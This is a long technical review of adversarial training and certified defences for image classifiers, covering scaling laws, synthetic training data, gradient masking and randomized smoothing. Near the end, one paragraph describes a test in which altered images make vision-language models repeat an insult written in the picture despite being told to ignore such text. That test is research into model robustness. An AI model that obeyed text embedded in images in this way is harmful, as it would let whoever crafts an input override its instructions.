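An ordinary network usually does no worse on new images if training continues after it has learned the training set. But in adversarial training, as Huang and colleagues describe, robust accuracy on test images starts to fall partway through, while the training loss keeps falling and clean accuracy holds steady. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) drew attention to this effect, called robust overfitting. The attacks are new each time, but they all start from the same 50,000 images, and a large network can learn the area around each one separately.

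Early stopping limits the damage. In the version Wu and colleagues describe, researchers set aside 1,024 training images, attack them with 40-step PGD after every pass through the data, and keep the network from the pass with the highest robust accuracy.

The early-stopped network from the 2020 paper scores 53.42%, over nine points more than the 2017 network. It is also twice as wide, but width explains little of the gain. In three other papers that tested the same method at both widths, the wider network scored only 0.71 to 0.79 points higher. Early stopping may not account for all of the remaining gain. A ResNet-50 from a 2019 software library for adversarial training scores 49.25%, so implementations of much the same method could differ by several points.

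*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* introduced the changes of late 2020. One was to replace the usual activation function, the nonlinear step in each layer, with a smooth one called SiLU. The usual function replaces negative numbers with zero, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. SiLU computes $x/(1+e^{-x})$, whose slope changes gradually. Both the attacks in adversarial training and the weight updates are calculated from slopes, so removing the jump plausibly makes both more accurate.

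Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network whose weights are a running average of the weights being trained. With the decay rate of 0.995 that Bartoldson and colleagues used, each update moves the average 0.5% of the way towards the current weights, so it mostly reflects the last few hundred updates. The average is less sensitive to the most recent training images. On RobustBench, the same design has a robust accuracy of 61.56% without averaging and 62.54% with it, and clean accuracy also rises slightly.

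### Real photographs and synthetic ones

*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) introduced the collection of extra photographs that most later work used. The clearest measure of their value comes from the late-2020 paper's comparison of WideResNet-70-16 trained with and without them. The extra photographs raised robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87% and clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10%. The 8.73-point gain in robust accuracy strongly supports the theory that robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning.

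In 2021, researchers found that they could get most of this gain without new photographs by using pictures generated by a diffusion model. Such a model learns to remove noise from pictures, and can then produce new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. The researchers trained the diffusion model only on CIFAR-10's own training images. With a million generated pictures, WideResNet-70-16 reached 64.20%, and with 100 million it reached 66.10%, compared with 66.56% for the best model that used extra photographs.

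The model trained with a million synthetic images also used a new form of data augmentation, which randomly alters training images to add variety. In the paper that introduced this augmentation, a model trained with extra photographs beat the previous record by 0.69 points using the same network. The augmentation may have helped more when photographs were scarce, so it could account for some of the 7.06 points in the table.

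Synthetic pictures probably help because they are harder to memorise, even though the generator was trained only on data that was also available to the classifier. The standard recipe since 2023 trains the classifier on 100 million pictures in total, counting repeats, with 80% drawn from a pool of 50 million synthetic ones. The classifier therefore sees each synthetic picture fewer than two times on average, and each real photograph about 400 times. To do well on the synthetic pictures, it has to learn patterns that hold across many of them.

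Wu and colleagues varied the mixture of real and synthetic images while keeping everything else fixed. They used 50 million synthetic images and tested the classifier with 40-step PGD, which gives scores about two points higher than AutoAttack here.

| Share of synthetic pictures in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
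| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Adding synthetic images to the training data raised this network's robust accuracy by almost 17 points, and removing all the real photographs lowered it by only 0.2 points. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.7% under AutoAttack with a model trained only on synthetic images, which would have been a record a year earlier.

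Larger networks and better settings achieve little without more images. The best model on the leaderboard trained without extra images, real or synthetic, scores 58.09%. A PreActResNet-18, a far smaller network, scores 58.50% when trained with 100 million synthetic images.

### Better generators

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used a newer diffusion model, EDM, to generate training images. The robust accuracy of WideResNet-70-16 rose from 66.10% to 70.69% with half as many synthetic images as before. For the smaller WideResNet-28-10, Huang and colleagues list 63.35% with one million EDM images. Reaching 63.38% with the same network had taken 100 million of the older images and five times as many passes through the data.

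Researchers usually measure the quality of synthetic pictures by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a neural network's responses to real and generated pictures. A lower FID is better. Bartoldson and colleagues varied quality by changing how many steps EDM took to clean up each picture, which lowered the FID from 35.54 at 5 steps to 1.82 at 20. Better pictures led to a lower loss at every amount of computing they tried. Their record model used a different generator, with an FID of 1.65.

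That experiment is good evidence that very poor images hold a classifier back, but it is less clear that realism makes the best ones useful. Huang and colleagues suspect that something else may matter more, citing earlier work that found diffusion-generated images easier to classify than real photographs. Easy images could help if they show each class's most typical features without the clutter of real scenes. None of these studies compared easy and hard synthetic images of equal realism, so the question is open.

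### Size, architecture and training time

The 2024 gain came in two steps. Bartoldson and colleagues first used about as much compute as the 2023 model, but trained a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million on more and better images, and gained 0.90 points. They then used far more compute to train WideResNet-94-16 on 500 million images, drawn from 300 million different synthetic images and the original photographs, and gained another 2.12 points.

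Redesigning the WideResNet has helped less. *Robust Principles* (2023) adjusted the architecture and raised the record from 70.69% to 71.07%, a difference of 38 images in a test set of 10,000. The 2024 record model used the ordinary design again.

Transformers now look more promising. A WideResNet scans a picture with small filters, whereas a vision transformer cuts it into patches and lets every patch draw on information from all the others. Earlier transformers did badly on CIFAR-10, and the best 2022 transformer on the leaderboard scores 57.58%. Wu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Their mixture experiment supports that explanation, since without synthetic pictures their transformer was no better than the WideResNets of 2020.

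A transformer with 85 million weights reached 71.31%, compared with 70.69% for the 2023 WideResNet, which was three times as large and trained on the same 50 million synthetic images for the same number of passes. A transformer with 302 million weights reached 72.17%, and 74.97% when trained five times as long, so longer training contributed more than the change of architecture. The transformers also needed a different optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates. Without it, the smaller transformer reached only 75.06% on clean images, while switching a WideResNet to the new optimiser gained only 0.11 points.

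At 500 million images, the transformer and the 2024 record model were trained for about the same length of time. The transformer scored 1.26 points higher, even though it used fewer distinct images and their quality was slightly lower. Wu and colleagues expect a further gain from training their network on the better images, which were not public when they ran their experiments.

### What new objectives added

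Many papers have proposed new losses for adversarial training, but early stopping achieves most of TRADES's improvement over the 2017 method without changing the loss. TRADES, a 2019 method that balances clean accuracy against robustness, scores 53.08% on the network used in 2017, nine points above the original adversarial training. Plain adversarial training with early stopping reached 53.42% on a wider network, or roughly 52.7% after allowing for the extra width.

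The best result for the same network without extra training images is 58.04%, from 2022. Five years of new loss functions, augmentation and training schedules have added at most about five points to the TRADES result, and the leaderboard does not show how much of that gain came from the loss functions.

IKL, a later loss, revises the part of TRADES that compares a network's outputs on clean and attacked images. In the results that Huang and colleagues collected, it added 1.88 points to plain adversarial training without synthetic images. With 20 million synthetic images, it beat TRADES by only 0.44 points and slightly lowered clean accuracy. Another method, ADR, had no effect on robust accuracy even without synthetic images. Both methods aim to reduce robust overfitting, which a large supply of synthetic images already does. The 2024 record model and the 74.97% transformer both still use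 TRADES.

### The MeanSparse record

In June 2024, a method called MeanSparse appeared to raise the record to 75.28% without retraining. It modifies a network that has already had adversarial training. When the value of an internal feature is close to that feature's average over many images, MeanSparse replaces it with the average. It leaves values further from the average unchanged. If a feature averages 2.0 and the threshold is 0.3, for example, a value of 2.2 becomes 2.0, while 2.5 stays as it is. Its inventors argued that small deviations matter little for recognising the picture but carry much of an attack's effect. Clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 93.68% to 93.60%.

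The replacement also hides gradient information from an attacker. Between 1.7 and 2.3, the output is always 2.0, so the slope is zero and gives a gradient attack no direction to follow. A larger change that takes the feature past 2.3 would still work. Evaluators combined the two versions of PGD in AutoAttack with the smooth approximation that had broken thermometer encoding in 2018. The gains disappeared on all three models for which the leaderboards report results from this combined attack.

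| Test and original network | Original | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, modified WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

These scores are only upper limits, so they do not prove that MeanSparse weakens a network, but they leave no evidence that it strengthens one.

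In a similar case from 2021, researchers added a component based on differential equations to a network that scored 66.56%. The score under AutoAttack rose to 71.28%, which would have stood as the record until 2024, but attack images prepared on the original network reduced it to 64.20%. RobustBench flags AutoAttack's result for that model as potentially unreliable, but not its result for MeanSparse. The automatic warning evidently misses some masking, and the correction depended on someone adapting the attack.

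The old figure can still mislead, because rankings by AutoAttack alone, such as Bunzel's, put MeanSparse first.

### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

CIFAR-100 has as many training photographs as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, so each class has only 500 photographs. Its record is much lower, at 42.66%, and RobustBench had listed no improvement on this 2023 result by April 2026. Extra training images helped here too. WideResNet-70-16 scored 30.03% when trained on the original photographs in 2020, 36.88% with extra photographs, and 42.66% with 50 million images from the 2023 generator. The best transformer on that leaderboard, from 2022, scored 35.08%. Off the leaderboard, Wu and colleagues reached 44.07% with their large transformer.

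On ImageNet, by contrast, the leading models are not WideResNets, and researchers usually start from a network pretrained on a large image collection. Wu and colleagues describe the leaders as transformers and take this as a sign that transformers do well when data is plentiful. Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, credits larger models with strong ImageNet results, naming a transformer, Swin-L, and a modern convolutional network, ConvNeXt-L.

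The architecture may matter less than this suggests. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, compared transformers with ConvNeXts and got their most robust models from a modified ConvNeXt. Their main change was to replace the first stage, which normally cuts the picture into separate blocks, with a short series of ordinary convolutional layers. This improved robustness to the L-infinity attacks used in training, and improved it even more against other kinds of Lp attack.

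Huang and colleagues also found little difference between the two designs. Starting from networks pretrained on large image collections, they reached 49.40% with a ConvNeXt and 51.62% with a transformer of similar size. Adding 4 million synthetic images raised these to 54.34% and 54.88%. So synthetic images also help on ImageNet, even though it has 25 times as many photographs as CIFAR-10 and the networks had already been pretrained on many others. The reported record is several points higher. The MeanSparse paper gives 59.56% for the best existing model it modified.

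### Learning from the generator's own features

A diffusion model has to recognise what is in a noisy picture to clean it up, and the values in its middle layers reflect this. Huang and colleagues used those values as a second source of guidance in adversarial training, a method they called diffusion representation alignment.

For each training picture, they add a little noise, pass the picture through the diffusion model and record the values from a middle layer. The classifier receives the attacked version of the same picture. A small extra network translates the classifier's own internal values into the same form, and training rewards the classifier when the two sets of values point in a similar direction. The full loss is

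$$L = L_{\text{AT}} - \lambda\,\text{sim}\big(g(h_{\text{classifier}}),\,h_{\text{diffusion}}\big)$$

where $L_{\text{AT}}$ is the usual adversarial training loss, $g$ is the translating network, sim is the cosine of the angle between the two sets of values, and $\lambda$ is 1.2. The diffusion model itself does not change. After training, the classifier works without it, so labelling a picture takes no extra computation.

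| Test and network | Synthetic pictures | Without alignment | With alignment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | none | 55.27% | 57.71% | 2.44 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 63.35% | 64.09% | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 67.31% | 67.86% | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-10, transformer | 50 million | 71.31% | 72.03% | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 35.72% | 36.27% | 0.55 |
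| ImageNet, ConvNeXt | 4 million | 54.34% | 56.42% | 2.08 |
| ImageNet, transformer | 4 million | 54.88% | 55.53% | 0.65 |

Clean accuracy also rose in every row. The diffusion model seems essential. When Huang and colleagues replaced it with a network of the same design trained to classify noisy images, the result with a million synthetic images was 62.62%, worse than with no alignment.

For WideResNets on CIFAR-10, alignment helps most without synthetic images, and the gain shrinks to about half a point when there are many. This is expected if alignment and synthetic images both draw on what the same diffusion model learned from the same 50,000 photographs. With a million synthetic images, training twice as long without alignment gave 63.96%, nearly as good as the 64.09% with it. The best CIFAR-10 result, 72.03%, beats the 2023 recipe but falls short of the 2024 record, which used a much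 larger network and six times as many synthetic images.

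## What adversarial training costs and what more computing would buy, 2018 to 2026

The 2024 record came from training a larger network on more images, which takes more computing. Adversarial training also uses about nine times as much computing per image as ordinary training. Two groups have each estimated that more computing would help very little on CIFAR-10, which suggests that more efficient methods or bigger computers would not end the stall.

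### Counting the passes

A forward pass runs an image through the network to get its scores, and a backward pass computes the gradient of the loss. A backward pass takes about as much computing as two forward passes if it computes the gradient for the weights, and about as much as one if it computes the gradient only for the pixels. An ordinary training step uses one forward pass and one backward pass for the weights, so it takes about as much computing as three forward passes.

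Bartoldson and colleagues did the same count for TRADES with a ten-step PGD attack, the usual recipe for leading CIFAR-10 models:

| Part of one training step | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Scores for the clean image, which the attack needs | 1 |
| Ten attack steps, each with a forward pass and a backward pass to the pixels | 20 |
| Scores for the clean and the attacked image, to compute the loss | 2 |
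| Backward pass to the weights, for both images | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

The ninefold increase in compute is the ratio of 27 passes to 3. Preparing the attack takes 21 of the 27 passes, so most attempts to reduce the compute needed for adversarial training use fewer attack steps.

Training compute is usually measured in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. A WideResNet uses each weight many times as it slides its filters across a picture, so a forward pass takes about 290 FLOPs per weight. Counting 27 passes per image, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that training a network with $N$ weights on $D$ images takes about $7{,}822\,ND$ FLOPs. Their record model had 366 million weights and trained on 500 million images, which gives $1.4\times10^{21}$ FLOPs. That is about seven times the compute for the 2023 WideResNet-70-16 and about a twenty-eighth of their estimate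 for Llama 7B. Llama 7B is a general-purpose language model from 2023, whereas the record model only sorts tiny pictures into ten classes.

### Free and one-step training

"Free" adversarial training, introduced in 2019, computes the gradients for the pixels and the weights in the same backward pass. It trains on each batch of images several times in a row, using each backward pass to update the weights and move the attack one step further. It goes through the training set fewer times to limit the total computation.

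One-step training goes back to the fast gradient sign method of 2014. Its attack takes computing equivalent to two forward passes and the weight update three, for a total of five. PGD training with ten steps and the original loss takes the equivalent of 23 forward passes.

Pan and Yao (2026) compared more than twenty fast adversarial training methods under identical conditions in *FastAT Benchmark*. They used each method to train a small network, ResNet-18, on the original CIFAR-10 photographs in three separate runs. The table shows some of their results under AutoAttack.

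| Training method | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 117 minutes |
| NuAT, one step | 50.10% | 49 minutes |
| LIET, one step | 49.99% | 43 minutes |
| Free | 44.34% | 33 minutes |
| One step from a random start | 43.09% | 32 minutes |
| Plain one step | 37.28% | 33 minutes |

Pan and Yao concluded that good one-step methods can match or beat PGD training. These methods used weight averaging, and they beat PGD training without it, which scored 44.33%. When PGD training also used averaging, the best one-step method scored 0.4 points lower but took about two fifths as long.

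Some fast methods are also unreliable. One, ELLE, averaged 32.46% over three runs with a standard deviation of 25 points, which is consistent with two runs going well and the third ending near zero.

### Why one-step training collapses

Researchers call such failures catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026) describes how accuracy under multi-step attacks drops to 0% within a few passes through the training data, while accuracy under the one-step attack rises sharply. Clean accuracy stays high, so a researcher who tests only with the training attack will think the run is going well. Robust overfitting, in contrast, is gradual and also affects multi-step training.

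In 2020, researchers found that starting the one-step attack from a random point often prevents the collapse, though this works less well at larger budgets. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, looked for a cause in the shape of the gradient. They had noticed that the collapse is common in L-infinity training but not in L2 training. The L-infinity attack changes every pixel value by the full budget, even the ones that barely affect the loss.

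They measured how many inputs really matter with a quantity adapted from quantum mechanics. For a gradient $g$ it is

$$\text{PR}_1=\left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2$$

where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute slopes. If four inputs have equal slopes, the result is 4. If the slopes are 10, 1, 1 and 1, it is $13^2/103\approx1.6$, and the direction of the one-step attack is then about 50 degrees away from the gradient. In their CIFAR-10 runs, this number fell sharply just as the collapse began. They concluded that the one-step attack misses the worst changes when the gradient is concentrated in a few inputs, which leaves weaknesses for a multi-step attack to find.

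Their remedy adjusts the attack for each image:

$$\delta_i=\epsilon\,\text{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1}$$

With $q=1$ this is the usual sign attack, and with $q=2$ every pixel changes in proportion to its gradient. The training program raises $q$ when the gradient is concentrated in a few pixels, so that unimportant pixels change less. No fixed value of $q$ worked well. Training eventually collapsed with values close to the L-infinity attack, and values close to L2 gave only 20% to 40% accuracy under PGD.

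The adaptive version avoided the collapse in every reported test and took only 2% longer than plain one-step training. On an ImageNet network fine-tuned at a budget of 6/255, plain one-step training gave 0.08% accuracy under PGD, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes, while the adaptive version gave 19.79%. On CIFAR-10, under Pan and Yao's protocol, the adaptive version reached 49.62% with a noisy start and an extra loss term.

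That the remedy works is better evidence for Mehouachi and Jabari's explanation than the timing of the drop, but other explanations are still in play:

- *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that a collapsing network almost completely forgets the features that several classes share.
- *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the attack pattern to a backdoor trigger, a hidden signal that a network has learned to respond to.
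- *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) blames a gradual drift of the weights.

These could be different views of one process. In practice, the collapse is now largely avoidable, and the good one-step methods cut training time by a factor of about two and a half. How much that speedup could raise robust accuracy depends on how quickly such accuracy grows with computing.

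### A trend from 320 models

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 CIFAR-10 models to find out. They used four sizes of WideResNet, two losses, two activation functions, attacks of 1 to 10 steps and two training lengths, each with and without a million synthetic images. The work took more than 10,000 hours on graphics processors. They divided the range of training costs into 19 bands, took the best AutoAttack score in each, and fitted a curve:

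$$\text{accuracy}=C\times(\text{FLOPs})^{0.01}$$

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times the computing multiplies accuracy by only $10^{0.01}\approx1.023$, which would raise an accuracy of 60% by 1.4 points. Electricity use grew almost in proportion to the computing.

The curve predicts later progress poorly. The set-up that used the most computing in Debenedetti and colleagues' study, a WideResNet-70-16 trained for 400 passes on a million synthetic images, reached 59.92%. By their formula, reaching 70.69% would take more than ten million times as much computing. The 2023 record model did it with the same network and only about five times as many passes, because it had 50 million better images. The curve shows how little extra computing helps when the supply of images is fixed. Debenedetti and colleagues saw signs of this, since models with synthetic images gained more from extra computing than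 models without.

They also had trouble reproducing earlier work. The recipe behind their 59.92% had scored 63.58% in the original paper. They rewrote the training program from the published descriptions and code and checked it carefully, but could not close the gap. They suspected that the leading recipes depend on small details of the set-up. An undetected mistake in their own program could also explain the gap, and they trained each configuration only once. RobustBench tests the trained networks themselves, so the original scores are not in doubt. The unexplained gap of 3.7 points is larger than the 3.0 points that Bartoldson and colleagues later gained over the 2023 recipe with seven times the computing.

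### A formula with image quality in it

Bartoldson and colleagues trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images from seven sources of different quality. In these runs, each network saw almost every image only once. Including their attempts to set a record, they made 238 runs and used more than $10^{22}$ FLOPs.

They then fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict performance from the size of the network, the number of images and the computing used. The main one predicts the TRADES loss $L$ on test images:

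$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}$$

Here $F$ is the FID of the synthetic images, and a lower FID means better images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. The third sets a minimum loss that neither a larger network nor more images can lower. Poor images raise this minimum and also shrink the second term, so adding more of them can remove less of the loss.

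For the record model, with the best generator's FID of 1.65, the three terms come to 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561, for a total loss of 0.695. Bartoldson and colleagues converted loss to accuracy with a straight line fitted to their runs:

$$\text{accuracy}=1.2575-0.7496\,L$$

This gives 73.6%. The model scored 73.71% under AutoAttack, but the formula predicts accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which tends to be about a percentage point higher. So the formula was off by only about a point for a model that used several times more compute than any run in the main fit.

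It also shows how to divide a given amount of computing between network size and the number of training images. With good images, the two should grow at about the same rate, roughly as the law of robustness implies. Earlier researchers had made their networks too large and trained them on too few images. Correcting this let Bartoldson and colleagues match the 2023 record with 20% less computing. A network half the best size needs only about 10% more computing to train to the same robustness, so a developer who wants a fast classifier can use a smaller network.

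### The forecast of 90%

The next table shows the fitted formula's predictions for larger budgets, assuming each budget is split optimally between the network and the images. "Perfect" images have an FID of zero.

| Training FLOPs | Forecast with the best images of 2024 | Forecast with perfect images |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{21}$ | 73% | 78% |
| $10^{22}$ | 76% | 81% |
| $10^{23}$ | 78% | 83% |
| $10^{25}$ | 80% | 86% |
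| $10^{30}$ | 83% | 89% |
| No limit | 84% | 90% |

The often-quoted 90% ceiling therefore depends on having unlimited perfect images. With the best images available in 2024, the ceiling is 84%. At $10^{21}$ FLOPs, perfect images would add about as much accuracy as a hundred times more computing.

Bartoldson and colleagues put human performance near 90%, based on a small test of their own, and estimated that training a network to match it would take about $10^{30}$ FLOPs, 700 million times the compute used for the record model. They calculated that 25,000 top chips of the time, such as Nvidia's H100, would need about 3,000 years. Chips ten times faster would still need 300 years. By the formula, the best use of that much compute is to train a network with nearly 3 trillion weights on 45 trillion different 32-by-32-pixel images.

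The formula also shows that reducing the compute used for the attack would help little. If adversarial training took no more compute than ordinary training, a developer with $10^{21}$ FLOPs could do nine times as much of it and would gain about 2.4 points. The best one-step methods save enough compute to gain about one point, but they also lose 0.4 points.

The forecast becomes less reliable the further it extrapolates. The runs behind the main fit used between about $2\times10^{17}$ and $2.5\times10^{20}$ FLOPs, a range of three orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Extrapolating one order of magnitude beyond that range is reasonable, and the record model's results confirmed the forecast there. But the forecast of $10^{30}$ FLOPs is more than nine orders of magnitude beyond the range, where a small error in an exponent can change the estimate of required computing enormously.

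Bartoldson and colleagues tried three formulas, and the ceiling depends on which one is used. The second has a more complicated term for image quality and a floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48 for perfect images, which lowers the ceiling from 90% to 87%. The third is a plain power law through the best results at each amount of compute, and it has no floor. For images with an FID of 1.76 and $10^{25}$ FLOPs, it predicts a loss of 0.50, or 88% accuracy, while the two formulas with a floor predict 80% and 79%. That difference of eight or nine points is more than half the distance between the record and 90%, though Bartoldson and colleagues considered the three formulas broadly consistent.

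The conversion from loss to accuracy is another weak point. The straight line fits the observed runs very well, but it would give 126% accuracy at zero loss, so the actual relationship has to flatten at some loss below those seen so far. If it flattens before the loss falls to 0.48, the ceiling is lower than 90%.

All the runs also used WideResNets and much the same training recipe. The large transformer from 2025 beat the record model after a similar amount of training. One result is not enough to tell whether transformers have a higher limit on robustness or just a small early advantage, and nobody has published a comparable scaling law for them on CIFAR-10.

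Each of the next few tenfold increases in computing should add robust accuracy, two or three points at first and less later. This forecast is much more certain than the estimate of the ceiling. It also explains most of what happened after 2023, since few groups can afford even one such increase for a benchmark of small images.

### Training on a billion images from the web

The CIFAR-10 studies are limited, however much computing they use, because their synthetic images come from generators trained on only 50,000 photographs. ImageNet researchers can add real photographs from the web, and their gains from scale have been much larger.

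Wang's 2024 system, AdvXL, trained transformers with up to a billion weights on DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.3 billion captioned web images. These images have no class labels, so the network learned to match each attacked image to its caption. A frozen language network from CLIP, a model that links pictures and text, turned the captions into numbers.

AdvXL reduces the computing needed by training in two stages. The long first stage uses small images and usually a one-step attack. The short second stage uses full-size images and three steps. In a test on ImageNet alone, shrinking the images to 112 by 112 pixels cut the computing by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy by two points. Robust accuracy was 52.5% whether the first stage used one attack step or three, but only 39.3% without the second stage. Using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about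 20 times as much computing.

The largest model reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation budget of 4/255, compared with 59.6% for the best earlier model, and used about 12 times the computing. Its clean accuracy was also five points higher, at 83.9%. The table compares smaller versions to show where the gain came from. It gives their accuracy under 20-step PGD and their computing relative to the first row.

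| Transformer | Images added to ImageNet's 1.28 million | Computing | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | none | 1 | 52.5% |
| Large | none | 3.4 | 54.7% |
| Huge | none | 11 | 54.9% |
| Large | 13 million | 3.4 | 56.1% |
| Large, trained longer | 13 million | 6.8 | 58.3% |
| Huge, trained longer | 13 million | 16 | 60.5% |
| Large, trained longer | 400 million | 18 | 62.2% |
| Huge, trained longer | 1.3 billion | 77 | 68.2% |

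Without extra images, going from the large network to the huge one tripled the computing and gained 0.2 points, while with 13 million more images it gained 2.2. From the first row to the last, computing increased 77-fold and the gain was almost 16 points. The CIFAR-10 formula predicts a gain of about four points for the same increase starting from $10^{21}$ FLOPs.

This is strong evidence that adversarial training doesn't always improve as slowly as it has on CIFAR-10, but it doesn't prove that large models avoid the slowdown. The perturbation budget on ImageNet is half that on CIFAR-10, earlier ImageNet models had used little computing, and AdvXL increased both the computing and the variety of real images. Wang saw no sign of levelling off, but the next published gain was small. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reached 71.54%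 on ImageNet with synthetic images and larger models, half a point above AdvXL.

### Robustness has to come early

The same approach works for models that have no fixed list of classes. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, trained a version of CLIP on attacked web images from the start. Earlier researchers had briefly trained a finished CLIP model on attacked ImageNet images, because adversarial training from scratch took too much computing. The new model correctly classified 60.0% of ImageNet images attacked at 4/255, without having trained on ImageNet's labels. The best earlier model got 42.5% right, and ordinary CLIP got 0%.

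The robust model scored 74.8% on clean ImageNet images, close to the 76.6% of an ordinary CLIP model. The gap was much larger on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, where the robust model scored 46.1% and ordinary CLIP scored 77.5%. The robust model was larger than the CLIP model and had different training data, so neither comparison isolates the effect of adversarial training.

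Adding robustness only at the end works badly in models that answer questions about images. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) connected image networks to a language model and trained the combined system on attacked images. This made the system worse on both clean and attacked images when the image network was an ordinary one, but more robust when it came from AdvXL. AdvXL's networks also kept more of their robustness on new kinds of images than networks adversarially trained on ImageNet alone. Malik and colleagues credit the training on captions as well as the scale, but AdvXL had more of both, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

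A developer can also use the extra computing later, by letting a finished model reason for longer before it answers. In early tests with OpenAI's o1, this barely helped against altered images, and the attacks' success rate fell only from 46% to 39% with the most reasoning tested. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, found that the benefit depends on earlier adversarial training. They told models to ignore any text in a picture, then altered the picture to make the models repeat an insult written on it. The instruction made the attack much harder against a model with web-scale adversarial training, but did not protect a model without any. In a separate test, extra reasoning gave a 20-billion-parameter model little robustness until the researchers adversarially trained the part that processes images.

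## Defences built on other principles, 2018 to 2026

The evidence mostly suggests that the stall is not specific to adversarial training, although that method produced all the leading scores so far and RobustBench excludes several other kinds of defence. Networks with mathematical guarantees, programs that clean an image before classifying it and a design modelled on the eye all score well below adversarial training at 8/255 under a strong attack. It is still unclear how classifiers built from image generators compare, because they are too slow to test thoroughly.

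### Proving that no attack exists

A certificate is a proof that no change to an image within a stated distance alters the network's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with such a proof. It is a lower bound on the network's robustness, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

The most direct method expresses the network and the budget as constraints and searches for a counterexample. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that exact search is NP-complete for common networks, so every known exact method can become impractically slow as the network grows.

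Interval bound propagation is faster. It replaces each pixel value with the range the attacker can reach, then works out the range of every later value in the network. These ranges are too wide. For example, if $x$ and $y$ both lie between 0 and 1, then $x+y$ lies between 0 and 2 and $x-y$ lies between −1 and 1. Adding those two ranges gives −1 to 3, but the sum is $2x$, which lies between 0 and 2. The excess builds up from layer to layer, so researchers train the network to keep its ranges narrow.

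This training makes the proofs work but lowers the network's accuracy. A comparison in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports that one such network has a certified accuracy of 35.3% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and an accuracy of 35.4% under attack, so the proof covers almost every image that withstands the attack. But the network classifies only 48.9% of clean images correctly.

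### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the network at all. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the version that later work uses:

1. Make many copies of the image and add fresh Gaussian noise, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to every pixel value.
2. Have an ordinary classifier label each copy.
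3. Answer with the most common label.
4. Use the vote to calculate an L2 radius within which the answer cannot change.

If the winning label gets a share $p_A$ of the votes and the runner-up gets $p_B$, the radius is

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma=0.5$, 90% of the votes for "cat" and 10% for "dog", the radius is $0.25\times(1.28+1.28)=0.64$.

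Changing the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. Of all the classifiers that could have produced a 90% vote for "cat", the easiest to fool has a flat boundary at right angles to that movement, 1.28 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud. With a standard deviation of 0.5, "cat" keeps its majority until the centre has moved $1.28\times0.5=0.64$ and reached the boundary. For any other classifier with the same vote, "cat" keeps its majority for at least that distance. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote alone cannot justify a larger radius.

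A program can only estimate the vote shares, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 10,000 noisy copies per image and accepts a 0.1% chance of error. Even a unanimous vote then proves only that the true share is above 99.93%, which limits the radius to $3.2\sigma$. A hundred times as many copies would raise the limit only to about $4.35\sigma$. For ImageNet, a diffusion model with 552 million weights removes the noise from each copy, and a classifier with 305 million weights then labels it.

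In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defence that anyone had made work on full-size ImageNet pictures. Cohen and colleagues reported these results, choosing the best noise level for each radius:

| L2 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
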